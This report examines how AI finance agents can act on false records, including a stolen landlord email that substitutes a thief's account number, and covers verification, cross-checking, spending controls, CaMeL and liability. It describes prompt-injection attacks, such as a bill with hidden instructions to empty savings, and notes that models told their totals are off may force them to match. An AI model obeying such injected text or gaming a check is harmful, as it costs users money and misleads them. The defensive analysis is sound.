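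For the tenant, the rule would mark the email with the new account number, and any summary of it, as untrusted. It is hard to think of two trusted sources that could confirm a private landlord's bank details, so the agent would have to ask her. Louck hasn't measured how often two such sources exist.

The rule also depends on the sources being independent. When Louck had an attacker take over two trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. When the system knew that both sources belonged to the same organisation, it counted them as one and the attacks failed.

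Knowing that a message came from the user isn't always enough to detect a false record either. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) points out that a system that identifies the origin of each message correctly can still accept a history in which someone has replayed, reordered or left out user messages. If the tenant approves a payment and then cancels it, a summary that keeps only the approval contains her real words but gives the wrong instruction.

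Two other limits matter more for personal finances. The rule controls the agent's actions but doesn't stop it from giving a wrong answer. A read-only agent, such as ChatGPT's finance feature, could still tell the user about a debt that doesn't exist, although it could say where the claim came from. The rule also doesn't catch false records from trusted sources. When a credit bureau puts a stranger's loan in someone's file, the loan reaches the agent through the proper connection, correctly labelled as coming from the bureau.

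### Labels, rules and the cost of asking

Showing a model where each record came from does not always stop it from acting on a false one. Motwani compared visible source labels with rules enforced by the surrounding program. Without any defence, the share of planted items that led the agent to do something wrong ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 93% for Llama 4 Maverick. Visible labels cut the share to 1% or less for four of the six models, but it remained at 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama 4 Maverick. Enforcement cut it to zero for five models and about 5% for Llama, where the successful attacks all went through a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten.

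Under the enforced rules, with no attacker present, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, 3 to 14 percentage points fewer than without the rules. The rate fell because the user's 105 requests with a known answer depended on 15 facts that had come from outside, and the agent needed one exchange with the user about each fact before it could rely on it. After that, the agent remembered the fact as the user's own. An agent that pays the same ten companies every month would therefore ask the user about ten times at the start and seldom again until one of the companies changed its details.

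Labels without enforcement led the cautious models to ask more unnecessary questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed only 70% of requests without asking the user anything, and more than half of its 155 exchanges with the user concerned a detail the user had already supplied. When the software merged the user's answer with an older untrusted note on the same subject, the result counted as untrusted, so the agent asked again. Motwani's enforced version avoided this by never merging trusted and untrusted notes. Without that separation, Louck's rule that derived items inherit distrust could greatly reduce task success. Motwani cites Zhan and colleagues' finding that giving each merged memory the least trusted label of any of its sources cut task success to about 5%.

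Motwani's simulated user always gave the right answer when an agent asked for a missing detail. But a real tenant who is asked for the landlord's account number might give the one in the thief's email. The agent would then save the false number as a trusted statement from the user.

### What signatures and receipts prove

A digital signature can show who sent a record and whether anyone has changed it since. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) applies this idea to an agent's tools. Each time the agent uses a tool, the program that runs it writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a digital fingerprint of both the request and the reply. The program then signs the receipt with a secret key that the model has no access to.

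Another program then compares the agent's answer with the receipts. If the agent reports a bank balance without having contacted the bank, no receipt exists. If it reports five transactions and the receipt lists three, the numbers don't match. In 1,800 made-up cases, two-thirds of which contained an error, this method caught 91% of the errors with a false positive rate of 4%. It should work well against agents that invent a balance when a tool returns nothing usable.

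A receipt proves that the tool returned a particular reply at a particular time, but not that the reply was true. Basu says that a tool with wrong data will still produce a valid receipt. In the experiment, 98.7% of the answers that the system marked "Fully Verified" were correct, and most of the rest were wrong because the tool's reply was wrong. The tools were simulated, so this percentage doesn't measure how often a bank or a credit bureau is right.

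A signature can generally expose changes made to a record after signing, but not mistakes that were already in it. If a bank signed each transaction, an agent could see that a data aggregator had replaced the bank's description with the wrong merchant. But if the bank had recorded the wrong amount, the signature would still be valid. The signature on a credit report would also be valid if the report included a stranger's loan. The date on a signed balance would at least let the agent see that the balance was a month old.

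Signatures on emails have the same weakness. They would help if the thief sent the rent bill from another address under the landlord's name. But in the original example the thief had broken into the landlord's own account, and a bill sent from there would carry a valid signature.

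## Which comparisons with other records expose a false one?

A false record often looks genuine by itself, so an agent has to compare it with something else. The easiest comparisons use other records from the same account.

### Checking that a statement adds up

A correct bank statement always satisfies this equation:

opening balance + money in − money out = closing balance.

This invented statement covers one month of the tenant's account:

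| Entry | Amount | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | | $1,200.00 |
| Salary | +$2,400.00 | $3,600.00 |
| Rent | −$1,450.00 | $2,150.00 |
| Groceries | −$86.40 | $2,063.60 |
| Phone bill | −$45.00 | $2,018.60 |

If the app that fetches the statement loses the phone bill, the calculated closing balance is $45 too high. If it counts the bill twice, the balance is $45 too low. In both cases the difference equals one of the entries, so the agent can look for an entry of that amount. If a program misreads the $86.40 for groceries as $68.40, the balance is $18 too high. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes an amount in cents by a multiple of nine, so a difference of 1,800 cents suggests swapped digits.

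Comparing the records with the change in the account balance can also show whether two identical coffee purchases are one purchase recorded twice. If both were real, the balance fell by the price of two coffees. The agent has to exclude pending charges first, because a bank may list them before subtracting them from the balance.

Checking transactions against balances requires every transaction between two known balances. OpenAI warns that some institutions share balances with ChatGPT but not the full transaction history. The agent can't do this check for those accounts.

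The equation also contains only amounts. If the tenant pays $1,450 to the thief instead of her landlord, the same $1,450 leaves her account and the statement still adds up. It also adds up if she pays a forged bill in full or if a merchant's name is wrong. Two errors of the same size can cancel out.

### Rules and unusual values

An agent can check a set of records against other rules. A loan payment shouldn't come before the loan opened, a closed card shouldn't have new purchases, and two unrelated bills shouldn't share a reference number. True records rarely break such rules, so these checks cause few false alarms. But a criminal who knows the rules can easily make false records that follow them.

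Anomaly detection looks for values far from the usual ones. Suppose a household's electricity bills average $90 with a standard deviation of $12, and the agent flags any bill more than three standard deviations from the average. It will flag a bill mistyped as $900. It will also flag a genuine $140 bill after a cold January and miss a fraudulent one for $120. Flagging at two standard deviations would catch the $120 bill, but also about one genuine bill in 20 if the amounts follow a normal distribution.

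A fraudster who has seen past bills can pick an amount close to the average. He can also raise the amount gradually, so that each false bill that passes the check makes the next one look more normal. Legitimate prices also vary, which is why Srivastava and Paul's payment detectors missed most overcharges.

A false account number is harder to disguise than a false amount, because it either matches last month's or doesn't. Comparing a rent bill with the previous month's will catch any account number a thief has substituted, but it will also flag every landlord who really has changed banks. It can't help with the first bill from a new landlord.

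### When two sources disagree

Two sources can disagree even though both are right. Suppose the user's credit report gives a card balance of $1,240, while the bank feed gives $310. The report may show the balance on 3 November, and the feed may show the balance on 28 November, after the user paid off $1,240 and spent $310. The agent can check this by adding the payment back to the current balance and subtracting the new purchases. The result is $310 + $1,240 − $310 = $1,240, which matches the report.

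Credit reports can also differ because lenders don't have to report to every bureau. A car loan that appears in Experian's file but not in TransUnion's may be real, from a lender that reports only to Experian. The credit score in ChatGPT is a VantageScore 3.0 based on Experian's data, and OpenAI explains that it may differ from scores elsewhere because other services may use a different scoring model, bureau or report date.

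### When two sources agree

Agreement is strong evidence if the sources are independent. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records are false, a base rate of 2%, and a second source confirms 95% of the true records and 5% of the false ones:

| | True records | False records |
|---|---|---|
| Second source agrees | 931 | 1 |
| Second source disagrees | 49 | 19 |

The second source confirms 932 records, one of which is false, so agreement lowers the chance that a record is false from 2% to about 0.1%. It contradicts 68 records, of which 19 (28%) are false. A contradicted record is worth checking further, but it is still more likely to be true than false.

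If the second source simply copied the first, it agrees with all 1,000 records, including the 20 false ones, so the chance stays at 2%. Often the agent doesn't know whether a source copied. Let b be the base rate and c the chance that the second source copied the record. Then

chance of a false record after agreement = b(c + 0.05(1 − c)) / [b(c + 0.05(1 − c)) + (1 − b)(c + 0.95(1 − c))].

| Chance that the source copied | Chance that a confirmed record is false |
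|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 0.31% |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 2% |

Even a 10% chance that a matching record is a copy nearly triples the remaining risk that the original is false. The error grows much larger with more copies. An agent that mistook three copies for independent confirmations would put the chance of a false record at about three in a million, when the actual chance was still 2%.

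Sources can also share an origin only in part. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) analyses a discount proposed by Wu, under which a group of m related reports counts as

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent reports, where ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, three reports count as 1.5, and even a thousand count as slightly less than two.

### Finding out who copied

When nobody has recorded where the data came from, shared errors can reveal copying. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Only one source is right about all five people. Two of the others copied from a third that had three people wrong, so a majority vote gets those three wrong as well.

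Shared false values are much stronger evidence of copying than shared true values, which are weak evidence because accurate sources will agree anyway. There are many ways to be wrong, and independent sources seldom make the same error. In the example, ignoring the two copiers gives the right answer for four of the five people. The fifth remains a three-way tie, which the method settles by giving more weight to the source that was most accurate about the others.

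The method uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that one source copied from another. Suppose independent entries are wrong 2% of the time, each fact has 100 possible wrong values, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. In Dong and colleagues' formula, each true value that two sources share raises the odds of copying by less than 2%. Each shared false value multiplies the odds by about 4,000, and each fact on which the sources differ divides the odds by five.

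Finding the copiers and finding the false values each depend on the other, so the method starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations until the results stop changing. The researchers report that this improved accuracy on artificial and real data.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the method fails when a source copies from a good one, because the two then share few false values. Such copying does little harm until the good source makes a mistake. The survey also describes methods that use the order in which sources change their data. An agent could use this order too. If a new balance always reaches a budgeting app a day after it reaches the bank feed, the app is probably not an independent source.

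An agent that works for one tenant may have only two or three records that give the landlord's account number, far too few for Dong and colleagues' method. But the agent has an advantage over that method, because the software around the agent can record where each item came from when it arrives.

### Do language models discount copies?

Language models don't reliably use information about where a claim came from. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave twelve models sets of five web pages about invented facts. In one set, every page dated the founding of a place called Veramoor to 1204, but the citations all led back to an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing.

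Seven of the models presented claims from a single source as established in 29% to 96% of 100 cases. The other five did so in at most 5%, and they still accepted 79% to 100% of similar claims backed by independent primary records. However, two of the five, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, seem to have reacted mainly to how the original post was written. When all the pages had the same neutral style and only the citations differed, these two accepted most of the single-source claims. That version is closer to financial records, because a bill with a false account number isn't worded like a guess.

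Some models could recognise a shared origin but failed to account for it in their answers. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it judged 97 of the 100 weak cases correctly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict to the summary reduced that number to three. GPT-4o-mini still got 22 of 30 cases wrong when given a map of which page cited which, but none when given the correct conclusion.

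These models are older than the ones now in use, but the remedy doesn't depend on the model, because the software around the agent can work out whether records share an origin and tell the model. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a strict rule under which the software traces each record back to its earliest acceptable sources and counts two records as independent only if both have such sources and share none. The model shouldn't rely on a document's own text to decide whether records share an origin. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a claimed source can change how much weight a model gives to evidence even if nothing confirms the claim.

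Models can also give copied records too little weight. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Gemini Pro accepted 64% of claims that appeared in a single unlabelled news report. When three copies came with a note that they all had one source, it accepted none, not even the true claims. An agent should give three copies of a bill the same weight as one bill.

### Asking the bank that holds the account

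The most useful second source is often the organisation that holds the authoritative record. Lenders can check a Social Security number with the agency that issued it. When someone makes a bank transfer in Britain or the European Union, the bank that holds the payee's account can check the payee's name.

Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes the EU version. The payer enters a name and an account number, and the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether they match. The answer can be match, close match, no match, or verification not possible. After a close match, the payer sees the name on the account.

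Checking the payee's name with the bank exposes the thief's bill if it still names the landlord but the account is in someone else's name, because the thief can't change the name in the bank's records. He could, however, change the bill to tell the tenant to pay a letting agent, and give the account holder's real name. The bank would then report a match, because it checks only whether the name fits the account, not whether that person should receive her rent.

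The British service, Confirmation of Payee, is older. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that it handles more than two million checks a day and covers over 99% of transfers through Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers. The regulator credits the service with preventing fraud and misdirected payments, but these figures measure only how widely it is used.

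The evidence that name checks work is limited. According to Vixio, a trade publication, the regulator found that the first phase had reduced accidental misdirected payments and kept scams from rising even more. The size of the benefit depends on what would have happened without the checks. A later evaluation, Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, found that scam losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after Britain required payment firms to reimburse victims, but it didn't cover name checks.

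False alarms are easier to measure. The table shows early results from two places:

| Answer | Natixis' *Verification of Payee*, France | Chronicle.lu's *Verification of Payee System Successfully Implemented by Luxembourg Banks* |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 66% | 60% |
| Close match | 13% | 19% |
| No match | 19% | 14% |
| No answer or not possible | 2% | 7% |

Far fewer than 19% of transfers can be going to the wrong account, so most "no match" answers must be false alarms. If one transfer in 1,000 went to the wrong account and the check caught every one, only one in 190 of the French warnings would be justified. Luxembourg's bankers' association blames mismatches on trade names, abbreviations and acronyms. For example, a café may trade under one name and bank under another. The "no match" rate may fall as people correct the names in their lists of payees, and Natixis has seen some close matches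 become exact ones.

A "no match" deserves more attention when there is already a reason for doubt. Someone who has paid the same plumber for years can reasonably suspect a spelling problem. The tenant can't assume that, because the account number on her bill is new. An agent that makes payments could ask the user only when the name fails to match and the account number is new. The check takes an average of 149 milliseconds in Luxembourg, according to Chronicle.lu, but it happens when someone starts a transfer, and ChatGPT's finance feature can't start one.

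### Asking the account holder

The account holder is sometimes the only source. If the tenant repaid her parents in cash, no bank record will show the repayment. But people don't always recognise their own transactions and accounts. The tenant may not recognise a shop listed under its parent company's name, and some people in the FTC study disputed accounts that they later recognised as their own.

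An account holder's confirmation of a payment is weaker evidence, because a criminal may have deceived the account holder too. Britain's reimbursement rule covers scams in which criminals trick people into sending the money themselves. In the rule's first nine months, payment firms returned £112 million to victims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. These victims had approved the payments, so they would have said yes to an agent that asked whether they wanted to pay.

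The wording of the question also affects how independent the answer is. If the agent asks "Is your rent $1,450?", a busy user may agree without thinking. A yes from someone who agrees to everything is no more evidence than a copy of the record, so the chance that the record is false stays at 2%. To answer "How much is your rent?", she has to remember the amount or look it up. If she looks it up in the email the agent already has, her answer adds no evidence, so the agent should also ask where she found the figure.

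### How well models reconcile accounts

Most tests of reconciliation use company accounts, which are more complicated than a household's. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) contains 160 expert-written tasks for simulated companies, 61 of them on reconciling records. The best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, met 59.4% of the grading criteria on the reconciliation tasks. The researchers selected tasks that earlier models did poorly on, so the score probably understates how well models would do on easier accounts.

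In one example, a model had to compare a law firm's ledger of costs paid for clients with its general accounts. Both showed a balance of $0, so the model concluded that nothing was missing and the accounts needed no adjustment. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense when they belonged in the account under review. The model had found the bills but hadn't opened the document with the relevant rule.

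Newer models do better. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now ranks Gemini 4 Argon first on the accounting test with 71.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 third with 70.4%, though these scores cover every type of task and the test has shrunk to 100 tasks. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that even the best models fully complete only a small share of the tasks on the first try. They are also inconsistent. In the original study, no model got more than 2.6% of tasks completely right in all eight attempts.

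*FinBalance* shows which contradictions models find. Six older models had to report that a set of documents was inconsistent and choose the right explanation from 23 options:

| Contradiction | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| A bank statement's closing balance conflicts with the listed activity | 98% |
| Money leaving one bank doesn't match money arriving at another | 97% |
| Two documents use one reference number for incompatible transactions | 68% |
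| A bill's subtotal, tax and total don't add up | 60% |
| The supplier's documents don't support a claim to recover tax | 23% |

The first result is encouraging for personal finance because it comes from the bank statement check described at the start of this section. The 60% for bills is surprisingly low for simple addition, though some models may have noticed the error but chosen the wrong explanation. Overall, the models reported an inconsistency in 80% of attempts and identified the right one in 72%.

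The models in *FinBalance* were often better at recording transactions than at adding them up. DeepSeek Chat's own balance sheets were exactly right 7% of the time, but 47% were right when a program calculated them from DeepSeek's entries. An agent should therefore leave the arithmetic to ordinary software.

Giving a model the software's results can make it worse at identifying contradictions in the documents. The researchers told three models how far their balance sheets were from the totals implied by their entries, and let them revise. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 points, but the models' scores for identifying contradictions fell by 13 to 52 points. The smallest of these drops could be chance. A model that learns its totals don't match may try to make them match when it should report that a document is wrong.

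Accounts can also add up after an agent makes a serious mistake. In one *Bank-World* task, agents had to credit a customer for two returned payments and charge processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, they credited amounts with the fees already deducted, then charged the fees again. Most of these errors left the customer $344.20 short. The account's opening balance, credits and charges would still add up to its closing balance, so the agent could have found the mistake only by comparing the credits with the original payments.

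## When should an agent act on a doubtful record, and how can it undo a mistake?

An agent is often still unsure about a record after checking it. The tenant's landlord may not answer the phone before the rent is due, or a bank may report that the payee's name is only a close match for the name on the account. The agent then has to weigh the harm of acting on a false record against the harm of failing to act on a true one.

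### A rule for acting

Let p be the chance that a record is false. Suppose acting on a true record gains B and acting on a false one loses L, both compared with doing nothing. On average, acting gains

(1 − p)B − pL,

which is above zero only if

p < B ÷ (B + L).

An agent might face a $2,000 bill that is due today and has a $35 late fee. If the bill is genuine, paying it now saves $35. If the bill is false and nobody can recover the money, paying it loses $2,000. The agent should therefore pay only if the chance that the bill is false is below 35 ÷ 2,035, or about 1.7%. If the bank could recover 90% of the money, the loss would be $200 and the limit would rise to 35 ÷ 235, or about 15%.

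The agent can usually also check whether the record is true. Suppose a check costs c and always reveals the truth. Checking is better than paying immediately if c is less than pL, and better than doing nothing if c is less than (1 − p)B. If a phone call takes $2 worth of the user's time, calling about the $2,000 bill is the best choice when the chance that it is false is between 0.1% and 94%. For a $40 bill, a call is worthwhile only if that chance is above 5%. At a base rate of 2%, the agent should call about the large bill and pay the small one without calling.

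The rule treats every dollar as equally important. But losing $2,000 could leave a tenant unable to pay next month's rent, which is worse than paying 57 late fees over many years. Someone with little savings should set a lower limit.

### Bad estimates and patient attackers

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. If an agent estimates a 1% chance that a bill is false when the chance is really 3%, it expects to gain about $15 on each $2,000 payment but loses about $26 on average. This error is hard to discover because 300 such bills would include only nine false ones instead of three, and no household receives that many doubtful bills. The company that runs the agent would have to combine results from many users to detect it.

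An agent can also go wrong by judging an unusual bill by the average rate of false bills. Suppose one rent bill in 5,000 contains a thief's account number, and one in 200 contains a new number because the landlord has changed banks. Only 0.02% of all bills are false, far below the 1.7% limit, but among bills with a new account number the share is 3.8%, which is above the limit.

An attacker can make the largest payments the riskiest. Suppose someone sends 50 honest bills for $40 each, then a false one for $2,000. Only about 2% of the bills are false, but an agent that pays them all loses half its money to the false one. Criminals with synthetic identities do much the same when they repay small debts before a bust-out. So a record of honest $40 bills, though good evidence about the next $40 bill, is weak evidence about one for $2,000.

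If an attacker knows that the agent asks about every payment over $100, he can send 20 bills for $99. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for agents that trade and make payments, warns that the most damaging attacks are often cumulative, with each step looking plausible. An agent therefore needs limits on its total spending over a week or month as well as on single payments.

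### Spending controls

In June 2026, Visa announced that it was connecting its payment network to ChatGPT. *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reported that Visa planned spending limits, required approvals and lists of approved merchants. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* reported that users would set these controls, while Visa would handle fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks, which reverse a card payment after a dispute. The companies hadn't yet decided what users would see. When ChatGPT Wallet launched in November, users had to approve each purchase.

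A spending cap limits L, the most that a false record can cost. A cap of $300 a month would prevent the loss of $2,000, but it would also stop the agent from paying the rent. Mao and colleagues describe the same trade-off between allowing large unauthorised payments and blocking legitimate ones. Separate caps for each payee would help. If the agent can send up to $1,450 a month to the landlord and $100 a month to the phone company, a thief who diverts the phone bill gets at most $100 a month.

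A list of approved payees lowers the chance of paying a stranger. It works against the thief with the false rent bill only if it includes the landlord's account number as well as the name, and if an email can't cause the agent to change it. Even a good list won't prevent the agent from paying an approved merchant twice or renewing a subscription that it wrongly treats as lapsed.

A delay gives people time to notice a false record. If people discover half of all false bills within two days, waiting two days halves the average loss from a false bill and raises the limit in the $2,000 example from 1.7% to 3.4%. The delay costs nothing if the agent reads the bill a week before it is due but $35 if the agent reads it on the last day, so agents should check bills when they arrive.

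The agent can also start with a step that is easy to undo or costs little. It could prepare a payment without sending it, or send $1 to the new account and have the tenant phone the landlord to ask whether it arrived.

Some payment systems for agents use escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides confirm that the deal is complete. Mao and colleagues describe a version in which another AI agent decides whether the seller has delivered. This can prevent a loss, unless the seller bribes or secretly controls that agent.

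### What CaMeL prevents

Even with spending controls, hidden text can determine what an agent does within its limits. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, was built to prevent this. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two language models and ordinary software. The first model receives only the user's request and writes a short program, for example to find the landlord's latest bill, read the amount and account number, and pay. The second model, which can't use tools, reads the bill and extracts the two values. The software runs the program, labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels against a set of policies before each use of a tool.

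Suppose the bill also contains an instruction to empty the tenant's savings account. The instruction can't add that step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the bill. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a test of agents' resistance to prompt injection, while agents did comparably well on their tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that any loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs.

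A thief who changes only the account number doesn't need to add a step, since the program already includes a payment. CaMeL's policies determine whether it blocks that payment. A policy that accepts account numbers only from the tenant's own list of payees would stop it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* gives an altered recipient address as an example of what such controls can catch.

A false amount is harder to block. An electricity bill changes every month, and the agent usually has to get the amount from the bill, so a policy that blocked amounts from outside documents would block every bill. If a clerk types $120 instead of $102, CaMeL can run as designed and still overpay by $18. A payment cap close to the usual amount would limit the error.

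Mao and colleagues distinguish between false data that misleads an agent's reasoning and a tool that alters a payment after the agent has reasoned correctly. To catch an altered payment, software can record the intended payee and amount, then compare them with the payment before sending it. This check won't catch a false bill that the agent has accepted, because the intended payee is then the thief. For false data, they recommend checking where the data came from and comparing the data with other evidence. Their review covers mainly blockchain payments and doesn't test the combined defence it proposes.

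### How often to ask

One safeguard is to have the user approve every payment. Bank of America wants a person to approve any money that leaves an account, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product officer, also expects people to approve most agent purchases at first. But he asked an audience to imagine approving purchases a thousand times, until the agent offers to stop asking.

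Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Visa benefits if paying is easy, and banks benefit if customers leave money in accounts that pay little or no interest. Agents could move that money elsewhere. Albu reports an estimate that paying 3% on such deposits would cost Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo together $47 billion a year.

Forestell's prediction that people will tire of approving requests is plausible but unmeasured. The British scam victims who approved payments to criminals may have read every prompt carefully and still believed the lie, and Motwani chose how often the simulated user would approve a bad request. Neither case shows how much less carefully people read prompts after they have seen many of them.

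Asking a user to confirm only the riskier payments can catch more false ones than asking about every payment. Suppose an agent makes 60 payments a month, five of them to new payees or with changed details, and 90% of false payments are among those five. If the agent asks only about those five and the user catches 80% of the false ones, that catches 72% of all false payments. A user who sees all 60 prompts has to catch more than 72% to do better. These numbers are invented, but if attention falls even moderately as the prompts accumulate, asking less often will catch more.

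An agent should ask the user about new payees, changed account numbers and unusually large amounts. This is close to what Mao and colleagues call supervised operation, in which an agent handles approved kinds of payment within strict limits and a person decides on the exceptions. A monthly list of the other payments would let the user spot small mistakes, such as a charge for a subscription she had already cancelled.

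When an account number has changed, the prompt should show the old and new numbers, state that the new one came from an email, and suggest calling the landlord.

### Repairing the agent's records

Deleting a false record doesn't remove its effects. Suppose a stranger's car loan appears in a user's Experian report. ChatGPT uses the loan in a budget and saves a financial memory that the user pays $310 a month for a car. If the user disconnects Experian, OpenAI will delete the report data within 30 days. But past conversations and financial memories stay until the user deletes them separately, so the false $310 payment could still affect later advice.

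The same problem can arise in Tax Checkup, a ChatGPT feature that estimates a user's income tax. If the user deletes a pay stub that turned out to be wrong, ChatGPT keeps the tax estimate. The user can update the estimate, but has to know that it needs updating.

An agent has good reason not to erase everything automatically when a user disconnects an account. The user may be doing so for privacy or because they have changed banks, and may want to keep the advice they received. The agent could ask whether the user believes the data is false or no longer wants to share it, and begin a repair only if the user believes it is false.

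The agent should first quarantine the record, keeping it out of answers and payments without deleting it. Next, the agent has to find everything it derived from the record, which is much easier if each note, calculation and payment links to the items it came from. The software can follow those links from the false record and recalculate each result without it. If a result changes, the software then recalculates whatever was derived from that result.

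Suppose the tenant's agent has already paid one month's rent to the thief:

| Item | Derived from | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The thief's bill | An email | Quarantine it |
| This month's rent, already paid | The bill | Ask the bank to recover the money |
| Saved note of the landlord's account number | The bill | Restore the old number after confirming it with the landlord |
| Next month's rent, scheduled | The saved note | Cancel it and schedule it again |
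| Budget for the year | The amount of the rent | Keep it, because the amount was right |
| Summary sent to the tenant's partner | The saved note | Send a correction |

The payments are most urgent because the thief may move the money and the next payment could go out before the agent finishes correcting its notes.

Without links, the agent can search for the false account number. That would find most copies but miss conclusions that don't contain the number. In the example of the stranger's loan, a note that the user "can't afford a larger flat" may depend on the $310 without mentioning it. If the agent can't tell what the note was based on, it should ask the user or stop relying on it.

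A false record can also return after it has been corrected. The thief may send his bill again, and Experian's monthly update will include the stranger's loan until Experian removes it. As the bureaus' trouble with reinsertion shows, the agent needs to recognise a false record by its contents, even if it comes from a different source. It should also remember that the user disputes the loan.

The quarantine has to be reversible because the correction may be wrong, and people sometimes dispute real debts on purpose. If the user later remembers co-signing the car loan, the agent should be able to restore the loan record and recalculate the budget.

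To warn other people and apps about a mistake, the agent needs a log of what it sent and to whom. Disconnecting ChatGPT doesn't notify them, change the user's Experian file, or affect other apps the user has connected through Plaid.

Mao and colleagues recommend precautions that make repair easier. Software should label every memory with its source, the time and a digital fingerprint of the original context, and regularly compare memories with independent records. Memories should expire, and the agent should refresh them before important decisions. With a 90-day limit, an undetected false memory would last at most 90 days, unless the agent refreshed it from the same false source. But true memories would expire too, so the agent would have to ask more questions.

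### Who bears the loss?

If nobody can recover the money, American law determines who bears the loss. For debit cards and transfers from personal bank accounts, this depends mainly on whether the payment was authorised. The statute, as published by GovInfo, generally limits a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50, but a customer who reports the transfer late may be liable for more.

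That protection normally doesn't cover payments made by someone the customer gave access to. According to the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a customer is "fully liable" if she lets a relative or co-worker make transfers and that person exceeds the authority given, unless she has told the bank that the authority has ended.

It is unclear how this rule applies to an AI agent, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. A court might treat the agent as the tenant's tool and conclude that she made the payment herself. Or it might attribute the payment to the company that runs the agent, to which she had given access. In either case, if the agent paid the thief because it treated his bill as genuine, the tenant would probably bear the loss.

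The position is different if a thief steals her login. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorised when a hacker gets a customer's account details from a company she shared them with and uses them to take money. Prompt injection falls between these cases because the thief never has the login, but his hidden instructions cause the agent to pay him. The CFPB's guidance, most of which it wrote in 2021, doesn't mention AI agents.

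Banks have tried to settle the question in their contracts. Wells Fargo's terms of 24 November 2026 treat an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you", as quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) notes that large American banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that some banks go further and tell customers they are on their own even if someone hacks the agent.

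These terms may matter less than they seem to. According to the CFPB's answers, a contract can't take away a customer's rights under the law, and carelessness doesn't increase her liability for an unauthorised transfer. If the tenant authorised the agent's payment, she probably bears the loss even without the new terms, and if a hacker made it with stolen details, the terms probably can't make her bear it. They are most likely to matter in disputed cases such as prompt injection. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the use of agents to lead to lawsuits.

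The evidence in such a lawsuit may be poor. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised, and that credit and debit cards give customers different grounds for disputing a purchase. Visa will ask, as it usually does, whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Forestell acknowledged that something could still go wrong in between even if both answers were yes, and said Visa was changing the data it collects to prevent this.

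A New York enforcement attorney quoted by PYMNTS thinks AI companies should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. That rule would give the companies a reason to build better controls, but it might not help the tenant, because her agent followed her instruction to pay the rent bill. To cover false records, the rule would also have to make companies responsible when their agents skip checks that a careful agent would have made.

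A bill proposed in Congress in 2024 would have extended protection to payments that a customer made because of fraud, and split the liability between the sending and receiving banks, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024). This might cover the thief's rent bill if the law treated the agent's payment as the tenant's own. It wouldn't cover a payment that went to a stranger because the landlord's office had mistyped a digit, since nobody committed fraud.
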